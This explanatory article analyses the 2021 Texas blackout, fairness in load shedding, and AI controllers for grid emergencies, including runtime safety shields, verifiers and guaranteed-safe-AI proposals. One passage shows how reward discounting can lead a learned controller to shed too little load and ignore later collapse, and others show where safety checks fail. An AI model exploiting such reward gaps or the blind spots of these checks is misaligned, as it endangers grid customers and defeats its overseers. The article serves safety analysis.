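| 1:55 a.m. | 59.31 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 a.m. | Rising | 10,500 MW |

The shortage kept growing as the operators responded. Between 1:44 and 1:49, five more generators tripped or ran down to zero, removing 1,712 MW of generation. Frequency reached its lowest point, 59.304 hertz, at 1:54 and was back above 60 hertz by 2:02.

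The Texas grid had spent 4 minutes and 23 seconds below 59.4 hertz. Texas rules allow generators to trip after nine minutes at that level, so the grid was less than five minutes from losing about 17,000 MW of generation. That was 28% of everything running, while the under-frequency relays were set to cut 25% of demand, so the relays alone would probably not have saved the grid.

The lowest frequency was also only 0.004 Hz above the relays' first set point. This narrow margin was less dangerous, because the first stage would have helped by removing 5% of demand. A few relays, controlling about 276 MW, acted although the frequency stayed above that point.

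The Texas grid still had plenty of inertia, between 254 and 349 GW·s. Its frequency fell by half a hertz in about nine minutes, whereas in South Australia in 2016 it fell by six hertz per second. The slower fall gave operators time to save the grid by ordering load shedding.

### Why the outages did not rotate

Load shedding continued for almost three days and peaked at 20,000 MW on the evening of 15 February. Generation outages averaged 34,000 MW for more than two of those days. Texas can import little more than 1,000 MW because its links to its neighbours are small. The grid operators to the north and east also had shortages, but they imported nearly 13,000 MW and cut far less load. ERCOT ordered the last customers' power restored just before midnight on 17 February.

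Utilities had planned to rotate much smaller outages. They had to keep 25% of demand in reserve for the under-frequency relays, and they also spared feeders with critical customers. If those critical feeders carry 40% of a utility's demand, 35% is left to rotate. A 14% cut in demand then keeps each remaining feeder off 40% of the time, and a 28% cut, the worst level in Texas, keeps each off 80% of the time. If critical feeders carry 47% of demand, a 28% cut takes all the remaining feeders, and the same customers stay off throughout.

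Some utilities found more load to cut by disconnecting feeders that they had reserved for the relays, which weakened the grid's automatic protection.

Megawatts cut and energy not supplied don't measure how an outage is shared among customers. If a utility cuts a fifth of its demand for 70 hours, it can rotate short outages so that everyone loses power for 14 hours in total, or it can leave the same fifth of its customers without power for the whole period. Both measures are the same in each case, but a house that loses heating for an hour or two at a time stays much warmer than one without heating for 70 hours.

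More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for up to four days. FERC and NERC cite a count of at least 210 deaths, most of them connected to the outages. The causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. The University of Texas Energy Institute's *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* gives at least 57 deaths, probably from an earlier count. Broken pipes and failed pumps also lowered water pressure, and authorities told over 14 million people to boil their water.

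Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the cost of the outages to the Texas economy at $80 to $130 billion. Even if the full 20,000 MW had been off from the first order to the last, customers would have gone without only about 1.4 million MWh. That makes the cost at least $57,000 per MWh, more than nine times the value for homes in the four-feeder example. The comparison is rough because some of the losses came from outages caused by ice bringing down local power lines, but it suggests that a value based on an evening without power is far too low for outages during three days of freezing weather.

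### Cutting the power to the gas supply

Many Texas power stations burn gas, and many of the wells, compressors and processing plants that supply it run on electricity. A gas company could register a site as critical with its local utility, but most of the production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed had no protection from load shedding. ERCOT told utilities how many megawatts to cut and let them choose which feeders to disconnect, so it did not expect its orders to reduce the gas supply.

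A simple model gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that for every 100 MW disconnected, the loss of gas takes away another 10 MW of generation. The utility has to cut that 10 MW too, which costs it 1 MW more, and so on. In general:

total cut = initial shortage ÷ (1 − generation lost per megawatt cut)

An initial shortage of 200 MW then requires a cut of 222 MW. If the loss were 50 MW for every 100 MW disconnected, the cut would have to be 400 MW.

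Nobody knows how much of the drop in Texas gas production was caused by load shedding. Production in the state fell by 70% from its January average. Across the whole storm area, FERC and NERC attribute 58% of the decline in gas production to freezing and other weather effects, and 23.5% to loss of electricity. But ice and wind also cut power to gas sites, and the investigators could not separate those outages from load shedding.

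The timing suggests that load shedding made the gas shortage worse but did not start it. Before ERCOT ordered the first cut, 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had failed, reduced output or been unable to start. Loss of electricity accounted for 15% of the decline in gas processing on 14 February and 21% on 17 February, when processing was at its lowest.

Texas passed a law in June 2021 requiring officials to map the state's electricity supply chain, including the gas sites it depends on, and update the map every year. A gas site can receive critical status only if it has prepared to operate in severe weather. This makes sense because keeping a feeder on for a frozen well only lengthens the outages for everyone else.

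### Did poorer neighbourhoods lose power more?

The choice of feeders can favour richer neighbourhoods even if nobody intends it to. *Community-scale Big Data Reveals Disparate Impacts of the Texas Winter Storm* (2021) compared the storm's effects across census tracts (areas of a few thousand people) in and around Houston. The researchers treated a drop in mobile-phone activity as a sign of an outage, collected reports of burst pipes, and counted visits to grocery stores and restaurants. Low-income and minority areas had longer and more extensive outages, more burst pipes and worse access to food.

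Other researchers compared satellite images of Texas at night before and during the outages. They found that areas with mostly minority residents were about four times as likely to go dark as mostly white areas, but income made little difference. The results of the two methods match on ethnicity but differ on income.

Neither method measures outages directly. Phone activity also falls when people leave home, and a household with a generator can keep its phones charged. Satellites pass over at fixed times, clouds block their view, and snow reflects light. The resulting errors could differ between rich and poor areas, which may explain the disagreement about income.

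A more basic difficulty is establishing what caused each outage. *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards* (2022) compares outages from the Texas storm with those from Hurricane Ida. It treats the Texas outages as reflecting operators' decisions and the Ida outages as reflecting how companies restored damaged lines. But the Texas storm also damaged lines, which caused some of its outages. To separate these from the outages operators ordered, researchers would need to know which feeders each utility disconnected and when, and utilities rarely publish this.

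Even equal outages would not do equal harm. A well-insulated house stays warm for longer than a mobile home, and a family with a car and savings can go to a hotel. If the aim is to equalise harm, poorer areas should lose power less often than richer ones. Ranking areas by willingness to pay would instead cut power to poorer areas more often.

### What fairness costs in extra shedding

Sharing an outage more fairly usually means cutting more load in total. Researchers call this increase the price of fairness, and its size depends on how they define fairness. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions ranging from equal outcomes for everybody to shares based on merit.

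*Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (Fang, Wang and Ding, 2024) found that sharing cuts more fairly adds very little cost. The paper simulated the loss of the largest generator on a standard test network with 14 substations, which left 440 MW of capacity for 518 MW of demand. Software that minimised only cost put most of the cut on three substations, and one of them lost nearly all its supply. Such software tends to cut remote substations more because supplying them wastes more energy in the lines.

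Fang and colleagues then limited inequality with a version of the Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| ÷ (2n(n − 1) × r̄)

Here rᵢ is the share of demand cut at substation i, r̄ is the average share and n is the number of substations. G is 0 if all substations lose the same share and 1 if a single substation takes the whole cut. Without an effective limit, G was about 0.8. Limiting G to 0.05 spread the cut almost evenly and added only 1.03 MW to a total of roughly 81 MW, which raised the cost by 1.27%. The cost includes a penalty of $500,000 for each megawatt-hour shed. This penalty is high enough to make the software shed load only as a last resort, but it is not an estimate of harm.

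Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, used a network of the same design but damaged it far more. They removed five lines at a time, which gave 9,765 cases in which some load had to be shed. One of their methods minimises the largest cut at any single location. In the worst case, this raised total shedding to eleven times the minimum. Part of the reason may be that other locations can lose as much as the worst-hit one without raising that maximum, even if cutting them helps nobody.

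Their other method minimises the total cut but requires a certain level of fairness, ε, between 0 and 1:

total cut ≥ (1 − ε + ε√n) × √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

The cut at location i is dᵢ, in megawatts, and the network has ten locations with demand. If the whole cut is at one location, the condition holds only for ε = 0. If the cut is split equally among four locations, the condition holds for ε up to about 0.46, and if it is split equally among all ten, for ε up to 1.

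| Fairness required (ε) | Largest increase in total shedding | Cases with no solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 142% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 234% | 813 |
| 0.9 | 402% | 1,715 |

Some cases have no solution because the damage can isolate a large town, and a village cannot lose as many megawatts as the town did. Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing shares of demand instead of megawatts.

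The gap between 1% and 402% has other causes. With every line intact, it hardly matters where load is cut, so spreading the cuts adds little to the total. With five lines gone, the shortage may be confined to one corner of the network, and disconnecting people elsewhere doesn't relieve it. A fairness rule then makes outages more equal by cutting off people who could have kept their power. Sundar and colleagues' figures are also worst cases, and percentages become very large when the unavoidable cut is small. A variant of their first method raised shedding more than 7,000-fold in one case. Since the whole network uses only 259 MW, the minimum there must have been below 0.04 MW.

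Giving some customers priority does not necessarily make load shedding fairer. When Sundar and colleagues gave two locations double weight, the cuts moved to other locations, and the average inequality hardly changed. But they could combine priority with fairness by adding a fairness requirement. At a moderate level of 0.4, the weights reduced the two locations' share of the total cut from 21% to 6%.

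Both models can remove any fraction of the demand at a location, but a breaker disconnects a whole feeder, so on a real grid equal shares are mostly possible only over time. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and colleagues, 2025) looks for the schedule that gives the worst-off household as much time with power as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. This ordering, called leximin, avoids the needless outages that other households could face if the schedule considered only the worst-off one.

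The network's layout limits how evenly a schedule can share power. In one example, three households need 2 kilowatts each and the supply is 4 kilowatts, so two can have power at once. If any pair could be on together, each household could have power two-thirds of the time. But the line to the second household runs through the first, so the second can have power only when the first does. The best schedule gives the first household power all the time and the other two half the time each.

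The best schedule is also hard to compute. Suppose supply is exactly half of total demand. Everyone can then have power half the time only if the households split into two groups with exactly equal demand, and no known method can quickly check this for every large set of households. Hartman and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can come as close to the best schedule as the user wants if the network branches like a tree, as most local networks do in operation.

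In dry, windy weather, utilities switch off some power lines to prevent wildfires, sometimes for several days in a row. In *Sharing the Load*, Kody, West and Molzahn (2022) plan these shutoffs day by day and count how much power each place has already lost, giving less weight to older losses. If the weight halved each day, a town that lost 40 MWh two days ago and 20 MWh yesterday would start today with a counted loss of 20 MWh, 10 from each day, and the software would tend to avoid cutting its power again. The researchers warn that fairer shutoffs may increase the risk of a fire, because the fairest line to switch off is not always the one most likely to start a fire.

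### Weighing harm before the emergency

A relay acts within a fraction of a second and cannot distinguish a smelter from a suburb, but engineers can use these calculations months earlier, when they decide which feeders get a relay and at which set point. ERCOT's rules, for example, require utilities to spread their under-frequency relays geographically so that no single area bears the whole cut.

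Deciding in advance which feeders to cut goes wrong when conditions change after the decision. In the four-feeder example, cutting B and C frees 230 MW during office hours. At night the offices might use only 30 MW, so cutting the same two feeders would free 140 MW and leave the grid 60 MW short. A computer could recalculate the choice every few minutes and arm the relays to match, as some special protection schemes already do. With D exempt, it would switch to cutting the smelter at night.

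The harm from an outage depends heavily on how long it lasts, which nobody can know in advance. The relays can be set without knowing this, because in the first few minutes most of the harm would come from a grid collapse. A rough choice of feeders is therefore acceptable as long as it removes enough demand. Operators can then swap those feeders for others before food spoils or houses get cold. ERCOT's rules let utilities rotate the customers whom the relays disconnected. Customers whom even a brief interruption would harm badly have to be left off the relays' list from the start.

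Utilities in Texas kept cutting off gas sites for days, and lack of time does not explain why. Grid operators did not know which feeders served the sites unless the gas companies had registered them. Two companies on the neighbouring grid to the north contacted gas suppliers during the emergency, then either left the sites connected or checked that the sites had their own generators.

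## What have AI controllers been shown to do in grid emergencies?

A relay with a preset threshold disconnects its feeder regardless of how much demand the feeder is carrying or what the voltage is elsewhere. A program that chose which feeders to disconnect during the emergency could take both into account. Since about 2019, researchers have been training such programs on simulated grids.

### Learning by trial and reward

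Most of these programs use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a score after each one, and adjusts itself to raise its total score. The program is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Its first actions are nearly random and repeatedly black out the grid, so it has to be trained in a simulator.

For load shedding, one round of training, called an episode, goes roughly like this:

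1. The simulator sets up a grid with a certain demand and certain power stations running, then trips a generator or a line.
2. Several times a second, the controller receives observations such as frequency, voltages and the demand on each feeder.
3. It chooses an action, either to wait or to disconnect particular blocks of customers.
4. The simulator calculates how the grid responds and returns a score, called the reward.
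5. The episode ends when the grid settles or collapses, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

A simple reward for each step could be:

reward = −(a × frequency deviation) − (b × load cut) − (C if the grid collapses)

The designer chooses the weights a, b and C. The controller maximises the sum of the rewards over the episode, but most algorithms multiply each reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay, so later rewards count less. With a factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collapse ten seconds away counts for only 37% of its penalty. Italy's grid collapsed two and a half minutes after it lost its imports in 2003, and a collapse that far ahead would count for less than a millionth of its penalty. A controller trained this way could learn to stop the first fall in frequency by shedding little load and ignore the generators that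 trip later.

### How the weights trade customers against collapse

Suppose a grid has 30 GW of demand and the controller can choose one of three load cuts after a large failure. The controller loses one point for each gigawatt it cuts and C points if the grid collapses. The last three columns give the average points lost.

| Load cut | Chance of collapse | C = 30 | C = 100 | C = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
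| 1.0 GW | 2% | 1.6 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 1.5 GW | 0.5% | 1.65 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 GW | 0.1% | 2.03 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

With C at 30, a collapse counts as losing all 30 GW, and the controller maximizes its reward by making the smallest cut, which leaves a 2% chance of a blackout. But a blackout usually lasts much longer than automatic load shedding. If the designer counts energy instead of power and assumes that a blackout lasts ten times as long, C becomes 300. The controller then maximizes its reward by cutting twice as much load, which reduces the chance of collapse to 0.1%.

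Rare collapses are also hard to learn from. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of causing a collapse per episode, 300 training episodes will include no collapses about 74% of the time. Engineers can simulate severe failures more often than they really occur, but the controller may then cut more load than it should in milder failures.

### The first controllers

The earliest work with deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, covered under-voltage load shedding and a brake that absorbs energy from generators that are speeding up. The tests used a small four-generator model and the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test grid with ten generators and 39 connection points, or buses. Most later papers also use the 39-bus system.

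These controllers were expected to cut less load than fixed relays, but a high average score does not rule out a disastrous action in an unusual case. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) pointed out that such controllers usually cannot guarantee the grid's safety, and added safety constraints to the training. A follow-up, *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021), added a barrier function to the reward, a term that falls towards minus infinity as voltage approaches its safety limit. The controller with the best possible score therefore never lets the voltage reach that limit.

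Both versions coped in simulation with faults that were not in their training. But training only approximates the best possible controller, and the reward has no effect once training ends. If the finished controller responds badly to a fault, the barrier function does not stop it.

### Load-shedding results since 2024

By the end of 2024, American researchers had tested a learned controller on an artificial grid modelled on Texas. The grid had more than 3,000 buses, compared with 39 in earlier tests. Across 56,000 scenarios, the controller reduced load shedding by 26% on average, and it did better than the existing rule-based control in 99.7% of them.

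The other 0.3% is about 170 scenarios, and whether the controller is worth having could depend on them. Suppose the old rules cut 5% of demand on average and the learned controller cuts 3.7%. If the controller only shed slightly more load in those 170 scenarios, nearly all of the reduction remains. If each was a blackout that the old rules would have prevented, and blackouts last ten times as long as shedding, the controller's average loss is equivalent to cutting 6.7% of demand, which is worse than the old rules' 5%. An average reduction in load shedding does not show which of these happened.

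*Deep reinforcement learning adaptive under frequency load shedding* (2025) adds a learned controller that can shed load to supplement the conventional relays, which stay in service as a last resort to limit the damage. On a modified 39-bus grid, the combination needed less shedding and kept frequency stable with little computation.

If the learned controller in this arrangement fails to act, the grid is no worse off than it is today. If it cuts too much, the relays cannot reconnect those customers. It could also disconnect feeders that the relays are set to shed, as some Texas utilities did by hand in 2021, and leave the relays too little load to shed after a second failure. A designer could prevent this by giving the controller its own feeders, but it would then have less load to choose from.

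Another design trains two programs together, one to choose how much load to cut and the other to choose how long to wait. Once trained, they run at individual substations and respond to changes in frequency, much as relays do, so they depend less on communication links that a storm could bring down.

*Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control* (2026) describes a controller that can change generators' output and shed load in stages. Its reward penalises frequency violations, the cost of its actions, and voltage that settles away from its normal level. It was tested on the 39-bus grid. A reward based on frequency alone would have favoured shedding load in Spain in April 2025, even though voltage was already too high. But a penalty on where voltage settles may do little against a rise that trips power stations within seconds.

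In *基于知识嵌入型深度强化学习的电力系统频率紧急控制方法*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a controller to trip generators when frequency is too high and shed load when it is too low. They build engineering knowledge into the training so the controller doesn't have to learn everything by trial and error. On the 39-bus grid, this made training more stable and led to better decisions.

Researchers can compare methods on the 39-bus grid, but it is too simple to include much of what has gone wrong in real blackouts, such as generators that disconnected too early and relays that cut less load than planned. Engineers can prepare a learned controller or a conventional scheme for such failures only if the simulator includes them.

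### Emergency control without shedding

Other controllers adjust generators to try to save the grid, so their results provide little evidence of how well AI can choose which customers to disconnect. They do show how much a controller's apparent success depends on what it is compared with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) trained a controller to set generators' output during a cascade, using 300 training episodes for each grid and 1,000 more for testing. The paper compared the controller's success rate with those of three crude strategies.

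| Strategy | 14-bus grid | 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Random output | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| All generators at full power | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| All generators at half power | 85.6% | 97.0% |

On the larger grid, running every generator at half power did almost as well as the learned controller. The difference was eight episodes in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The learned controller did well on both grids, whereas the best crude strategy on one grid did worse on the other. But random output is easy to beat, and a fair test of a load-shedding controller would compare it with well-tuned relays.

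Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, gave each generator its own small controller, which also receives the frequency deviations of the two most strongly connected generators. After a fault, the controllers damp the swings between generators. They stabilised the 39-bus grid in all 24 trials, on average 72% faster than a single central controller and with a seventh to a fourteenth of the control power.

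The trials covered five faults used in training and three new ones. Even if the trials had randomly sampled real faults, 24 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

### Checking each action before it happens

A runtime shield is a separate program that checks each action a learned controller proposes and blocks those it predicts to be unsafe. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, April 2026) tested one on line switching. The shield simulates each action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its limit. Malik removed a line from a 14-bus grid, let each controller run for up to 200 steps, and averaged the results over 20 episodes.

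| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Basic, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped the basic controller survive three times as long, but lines still reached an average peak of 114% of their limit. The controller could only disconnect a line or do nothing. When the shield blocked an action, the controller did nothing, which did not relieve lines that the original failure had already overloaded.

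The two-level controller, in which one part chooses a goal and another carries it out, did far better. Its shield blocked only one action every four episodes, so most of the improvement probably came from better proposals rather than from the shield. On a larger grid that the controllers had not trained on, even the basic controller without a shield survived all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 88%, compared with 87% for the full system. That contradicts the paper's conclusion that basic reinforcement learning is insufficient. The paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures, so its results need independent confirmation.

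### Safety checks in routine frequency control

Routine frequency control adjusts power stations' output to correct small imbalances before any relay needs to act. Shamseldein (*Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, 2026) trained a network of the type used in language models to do this on a 140-bus model of the north-eastern North American grid. The network learned from records of a conventional controller, so it did not need to experiment on a grid. The records in this test came from a simulator, but operators could in principle use their own archives.

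Each proposal goes through two checks. The first estimates line flows and voltages in about 2 milliseconds. The second treats the whole grid as one spinning machine and predicts its frequency over the next second. The full cycle takes about 10 milliseconds, far less than a relay and its breaker take, so computing time should not be an obstacle even in an emergency.

Compared with conventional control, the system reduced the accumulated error in frequency and in flows between regions by more than 99%. But frequency fell as low as 59.4 hertz, the level at which the model's relays begin to shed load. The second check rejects any action if it predicts that frequency will change by more than 0.5 hertz per second. The check would probably reject every action after a large failure, when intervention is most needed, because frequency may then fall faster than this limit whatever the controller does.

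Other methods correct an unsafe proposal instead of rejecting it. A control barrier function limits how quickly the grid may approach a safety limit. Unlike the barrier in the 2021 reward, it works during operation. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) uses one to keep the grid within safety limits while changing an existing controller's commands as little as possible. The method also covers voltage, which many earlier versions left out of the model. *Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety* (Mo and Liu, 2025) applies the idea to a controller that involves no learning. It accounts for each generator's maximum output, since a command to exceed it would have no effect.

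Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems*, present a controller for a battery that supports grid frequency. The battery's power electronics can start to oscillate against the grid, so the controller uses safe projection, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The researchers report stable operation 100% of the time. However, a second neural network classifies which commands are stable, so the guarantee depends on that network's accuracy.

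*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to imitate the best responses that an optimiser calculated in advance. Wind turbines then use the network to support a small diesel-and-wind grid. The training accepts only networks that provably let disturbances die away. The abstract says frequency will always stay within set limits, but the proof does not cover those limits, and in detailed simulations frequency stayed "close to" them.

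These guarantees differ in what they cover and in what happens when no acceptable action exists.

| Source | What is guaranteed | Under which conditions | If no action passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik | Predicted line flows stay within limits for one step | The simulator predicts the next step correctly | The controller does nothing |
| Shamseldein | Predicted flows, voltages and frequency stay within limits | Simplified models that miss swings between regions | Conventional control takes over |
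| Albustami and colleagues | Frequency and voltage stay within limits | They start within limits, disturbances are smooth and bounded, and the controller has enough power to act | The filter relaxes the limit by the smallest amount it can |
| Liu and colleagues | The battery does not oscillate against the grid | The neural network classifies stability correctly | The search keeps one known stable command to return to |
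| Kamal and colleagues | Disturbances die away | A simplified linear model of the small grid | No check during operation |

None of these guarantees covers the sudden loss of a fifth of a grid's supply. Albustami and colleagues exclude such switching from their proof because its mathematics does not handle the jump in power balance when a generator trips or a breaker opens to shed load. They also exclude recovery after a limit has been crossed.

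Doing nothing or returning to conventional control does little harm in routine operation, but either fallback may allow the grid to collapse during a severe shortage.

### Searching for the worst case

Random tests can miss a learned controller's worst mistakes. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) used an optimiser to look for them in neural networks that choose which lines to switch off. After the network chooses, another program adjusts generation and sheds load if necessary. The optimiser could vary demand by up to 25% in either direction as it searched for the pattern that would lead to the most shedding. In all twelve cases, it found a pattern that led to more shedding than any produced by random sampling.

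In the worst pattern on a 14-bus grid, customers drew less reactive power than normal, although a higher draw usually makes shedding more likely. According to the paper, the lower draw led the network to switch off more lines. An engineer listing dangerous conditions from experience would probably have left this one out.

The method has only been shown on small grids, and it finds the worst case only within the range of conditions it searches. But it is more useful to a reviewer than an average score, because a pattern that causes heavy shedding can be used to retrain the controller or as a reason to reject it.

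### What grid operators use today

None of these works reports a learned controller that disconnects customers on a real grid. Malik describes the use of such controllers on real grids as limited, and Shamseldein calls the use of deep reinforcement learning in control rooms "virtually non-existent". Both remarks come from the introductions to academic papers, not from surveys of operators. Utilities publish little about their emergency schemes, so an unannounced trial is possible. State Grid Corporation of China, which runs most of the country's network, is one of the organisations behind the 2026 multi-objective controller. This suggests that a large operator is interested, but it is not evidence that the company uses the controller.

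The automatic schemes that operators have described in detail, such as those in Queensland, France and South Australia, use tables, fixed boundaries and formulas that engineers can read. These rules can adapt to conditions without machine learning. *Dynamic modelling of coordinated UFLS and DER shedding* (2026) reports that eastern Australia has begun to roll out dynamic arming, a one-line rule that adapts each relay to the direction of power flow.

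AI could also help well before an emergency, when people have time to check its output. *A Corrective Frequency-Constrained Unit Commitment with Data-driven Estimation of Optimal UFLS* (2025) uses data to estimate how much load relays would have to shed if a given power station failed. A scheduling program then uses this estimate to decide which stations to run and how much reserve to hold. For a small Spanish island grid, the program relaxed the usual reserve requirement, but in simulations with the island's existing relays, frequency still fell below 48 hertz less often than under the standard schedule.

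Engineers can also compute relay settings without machine learning. *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) treats the choice of settings as an optimisation problem that includes the grid's dynamics and the constraint that a breaker is either open or closed. Engineers can inspect the resulting settings before installing them.

A learned controller that trips breakers directly would be harder to approve. In North America, it would probably count as a special protection scheme if it acted across the grid, so outside reviewers would have to examine it. They can't check a neural network line by line as they can an arming table, so they would have to rely on tests or on proofs about its behavior.

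An operator could first run the controller alongside the existing scheme, without connecting it to any breakers, and compare the two after each disturbance. This would be safe but slow. Queensland's two lines have tripped together so rarely that, at the same rate, collecting the 59 successes needed to show 95% reliability would take about 190 years.

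## How can a controller be called safe when every action harms someone?

Building a track record would take 190 years, so some researchers want AI controllers to come with a mathematical guarantee of safety before anyone connects them to a breaker. Such a proof needs a definition of "safe" that allows some harm, because no controller can avoid harming anyone on a grid that has just lost a fifth of its supply.

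### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in AI systems that run critical equipment. They propose a family of methods with three parts:

- A world model predicts what each action would do. For load shedding, it would include the equations for frequency and voltage, the demand on each feeder, and the ways generators can fail.
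- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, for example that frequency stays above 47.5 hertz.
- A verifier checks the AI against the specification and produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The AI can remain a black box because the guarantee comes from the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 (no guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and they consider only grades 8 to 10 strong. Testing a learned load-shedding controller on thousands of random scenarios would probably count as grade 2 or 3.

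Grids suit this approach better than most things AI might control because engineers can write much of the world model by hand from known physics, as they already do for aircraft controllers. The specification is harder to write.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that switching off an AI controller can be dangerous, for example in a moving car. They therefore want a monitor that detects when the world model no longer fits, and a trustworthy backup that then brings the system to a safe state. A car can usually reach such a state by pulling over and stopping, but a grid that is 6 GW short has none within reach.

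### What happened to the British programme

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. Dalrymple was the first director of the programme, which originally aimed to demonstrate guaranteed AI in physical systems. In April 2025, the University of Oxford (2025) announced that ARIA would fund a grid project at the university.

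That project trains many small controllers together to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. PSAL Oxford's project page, *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists no work on emergency load shedding. The closest result is a method for data centres to reduce their processors' power use when frequency changes, which relieves the grid without disconnecting anyone.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the agency has since cancelled its planned second call for physical applications and is concentrating on cybersecurity, because AI advanced faster than expected. Projects already under way will run to completion. Balancing energy grids is still listed as a possible use, but the programme ends in late 2027.

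In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme plan she published as its new director in May 2026, Ammann warns that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She suggests using certificates instead. A certificate could, for example, be a formula that gives every state of the grid a number that always falls as the grid settles. Finding such a formula is hard, but a small program can check it with much less computation.

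### When no action satisfies every rule

Albustami and colleagues, whose safety filter for grid controllers came up earlier, write each limit as a quantity that must not become negative. For frequency f on a 50-hertz grid with a permitted deviation of 0.5 hertz, the condition is:

h = 0.5² − (f − 50)² ≥ 0

At 49.8 hertz, h is 0.21 and the limit holds. At 49.4 hertz, h is −0.11 and it does not.

A grid can be within its limits now and still be unsafe, because it may be about to leave them. A safe set contains only states within the limits, and from each of them some available action keeps the grid inside the set, whatever disturbance in the model comes next. If the grid starts in the safe set and the controller always picks such an action, the grid never breaks a limit.

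Immediately after a grid loses 6 GW, its frequency is still 50 hertz and nobody has lost power. Every limit still holds, but if the rules include "cut nobody", the grid has already left the safe set because no action can now satisfy every rule. If the permitted frequency deviation is 0.5 hertz, all European load shedding happens outside the safe set, because the first relays act at 49.0 hertz, below the 49.5 hertz limit.

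Suppose a grid must cut 6 GW of load to avoid collapse, even after counting its reserves. Relays can cut 5 GW by opening feeders that serve no protected sites. The other feeders they can open carry several more gigawatts, but these supply hospitals and other protected sites.

| Action | Frequency stays above 47.5 Hz | No protected site cut | Nobody cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut nothing | No | Only until the grid collapses | Only until the grid collapses |
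| Cut the 5 GW of unprotected load | No | Only until the grid collapses | No |
| Cut the 5 GW and 1 GW of protected load | Yes | No | No |

No row satisfies all three rules. Cutting 5 GW only delays the collapse, because it leaves a deficit of 1 GW. With 120 GW·s of stored energy, as in the first load-shedding example, that deficit lowers frequency by about 0.2 hertz per second, so frequency falls from 48.5 to 47.5 hertz in about five seconds.

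A safety filter designed for normal operation cannot choose well when every action harms someone. The shield that Malik describes replaces an unsafe action with the safe action that changes the fewest controls, so it has no solution when no action is safe. The number of controls changed is also a poor measure of harm, since opening a hospital's feeder and opening a car park's feeder each count as one change.

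### Harm compared with what?

Load shedding might still count as harmless if the specification compared it with a blackout. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm based on such a comparison, in which an action harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than a default and a different action would have led to a better one.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a household's normal supply might be valued at 1, an hour's outage at 0.9 and a day-long blackout at 0.4. If harm is measured against a default of normal supply, a controller that cuts the household's power for an hour harms it, provided the controller could have cut another feeder instead. Almost every cut in an emergency then counts as harm, and "harm nobody" is again impossible.

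If the default is what would have happened had the controller done nothing, the household is better off than under the default and has not been harmed. But this default makes too many actions count as harmless. A controller could cut power to a hospital while leaving a shopping centre lit, and the patients would not count as harmed if the blackout would have been at least as bad for them.

Ammann gives, as an example of a specification, a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. That is a sensible minimum for a grid because it rules out controllers that make matters worse, such as one that sheds load on a false alarm. To rule out needless harm in a real emergency, the specification must also compare each cut with the other cuts available.

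### Solving the rules in order

Ranking the rules is one way to make that comparison. The controller satisfies the most important rule as far as it can, then the next most important without giving up anything on the first, and so on. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ measure how badly an action breaks each rule, it solves three problems in turn:

1. Find the smallest possible v₁.
2. Among the actions that achieve it, find the smallest v₂.
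3. Among the actions still left, find the smallest v₃.

In the example, the priorities might be, in order, to keep frequency above 47.5 hertz, cut as little protected load as possible, and cut as little load as possible overall. The first requires a cut of at least 6 GW. The second uses all 5 GW of unprotected load and limits the protected cut to 1 GW. The third stops the controller from cutting more than 6 GW in total.

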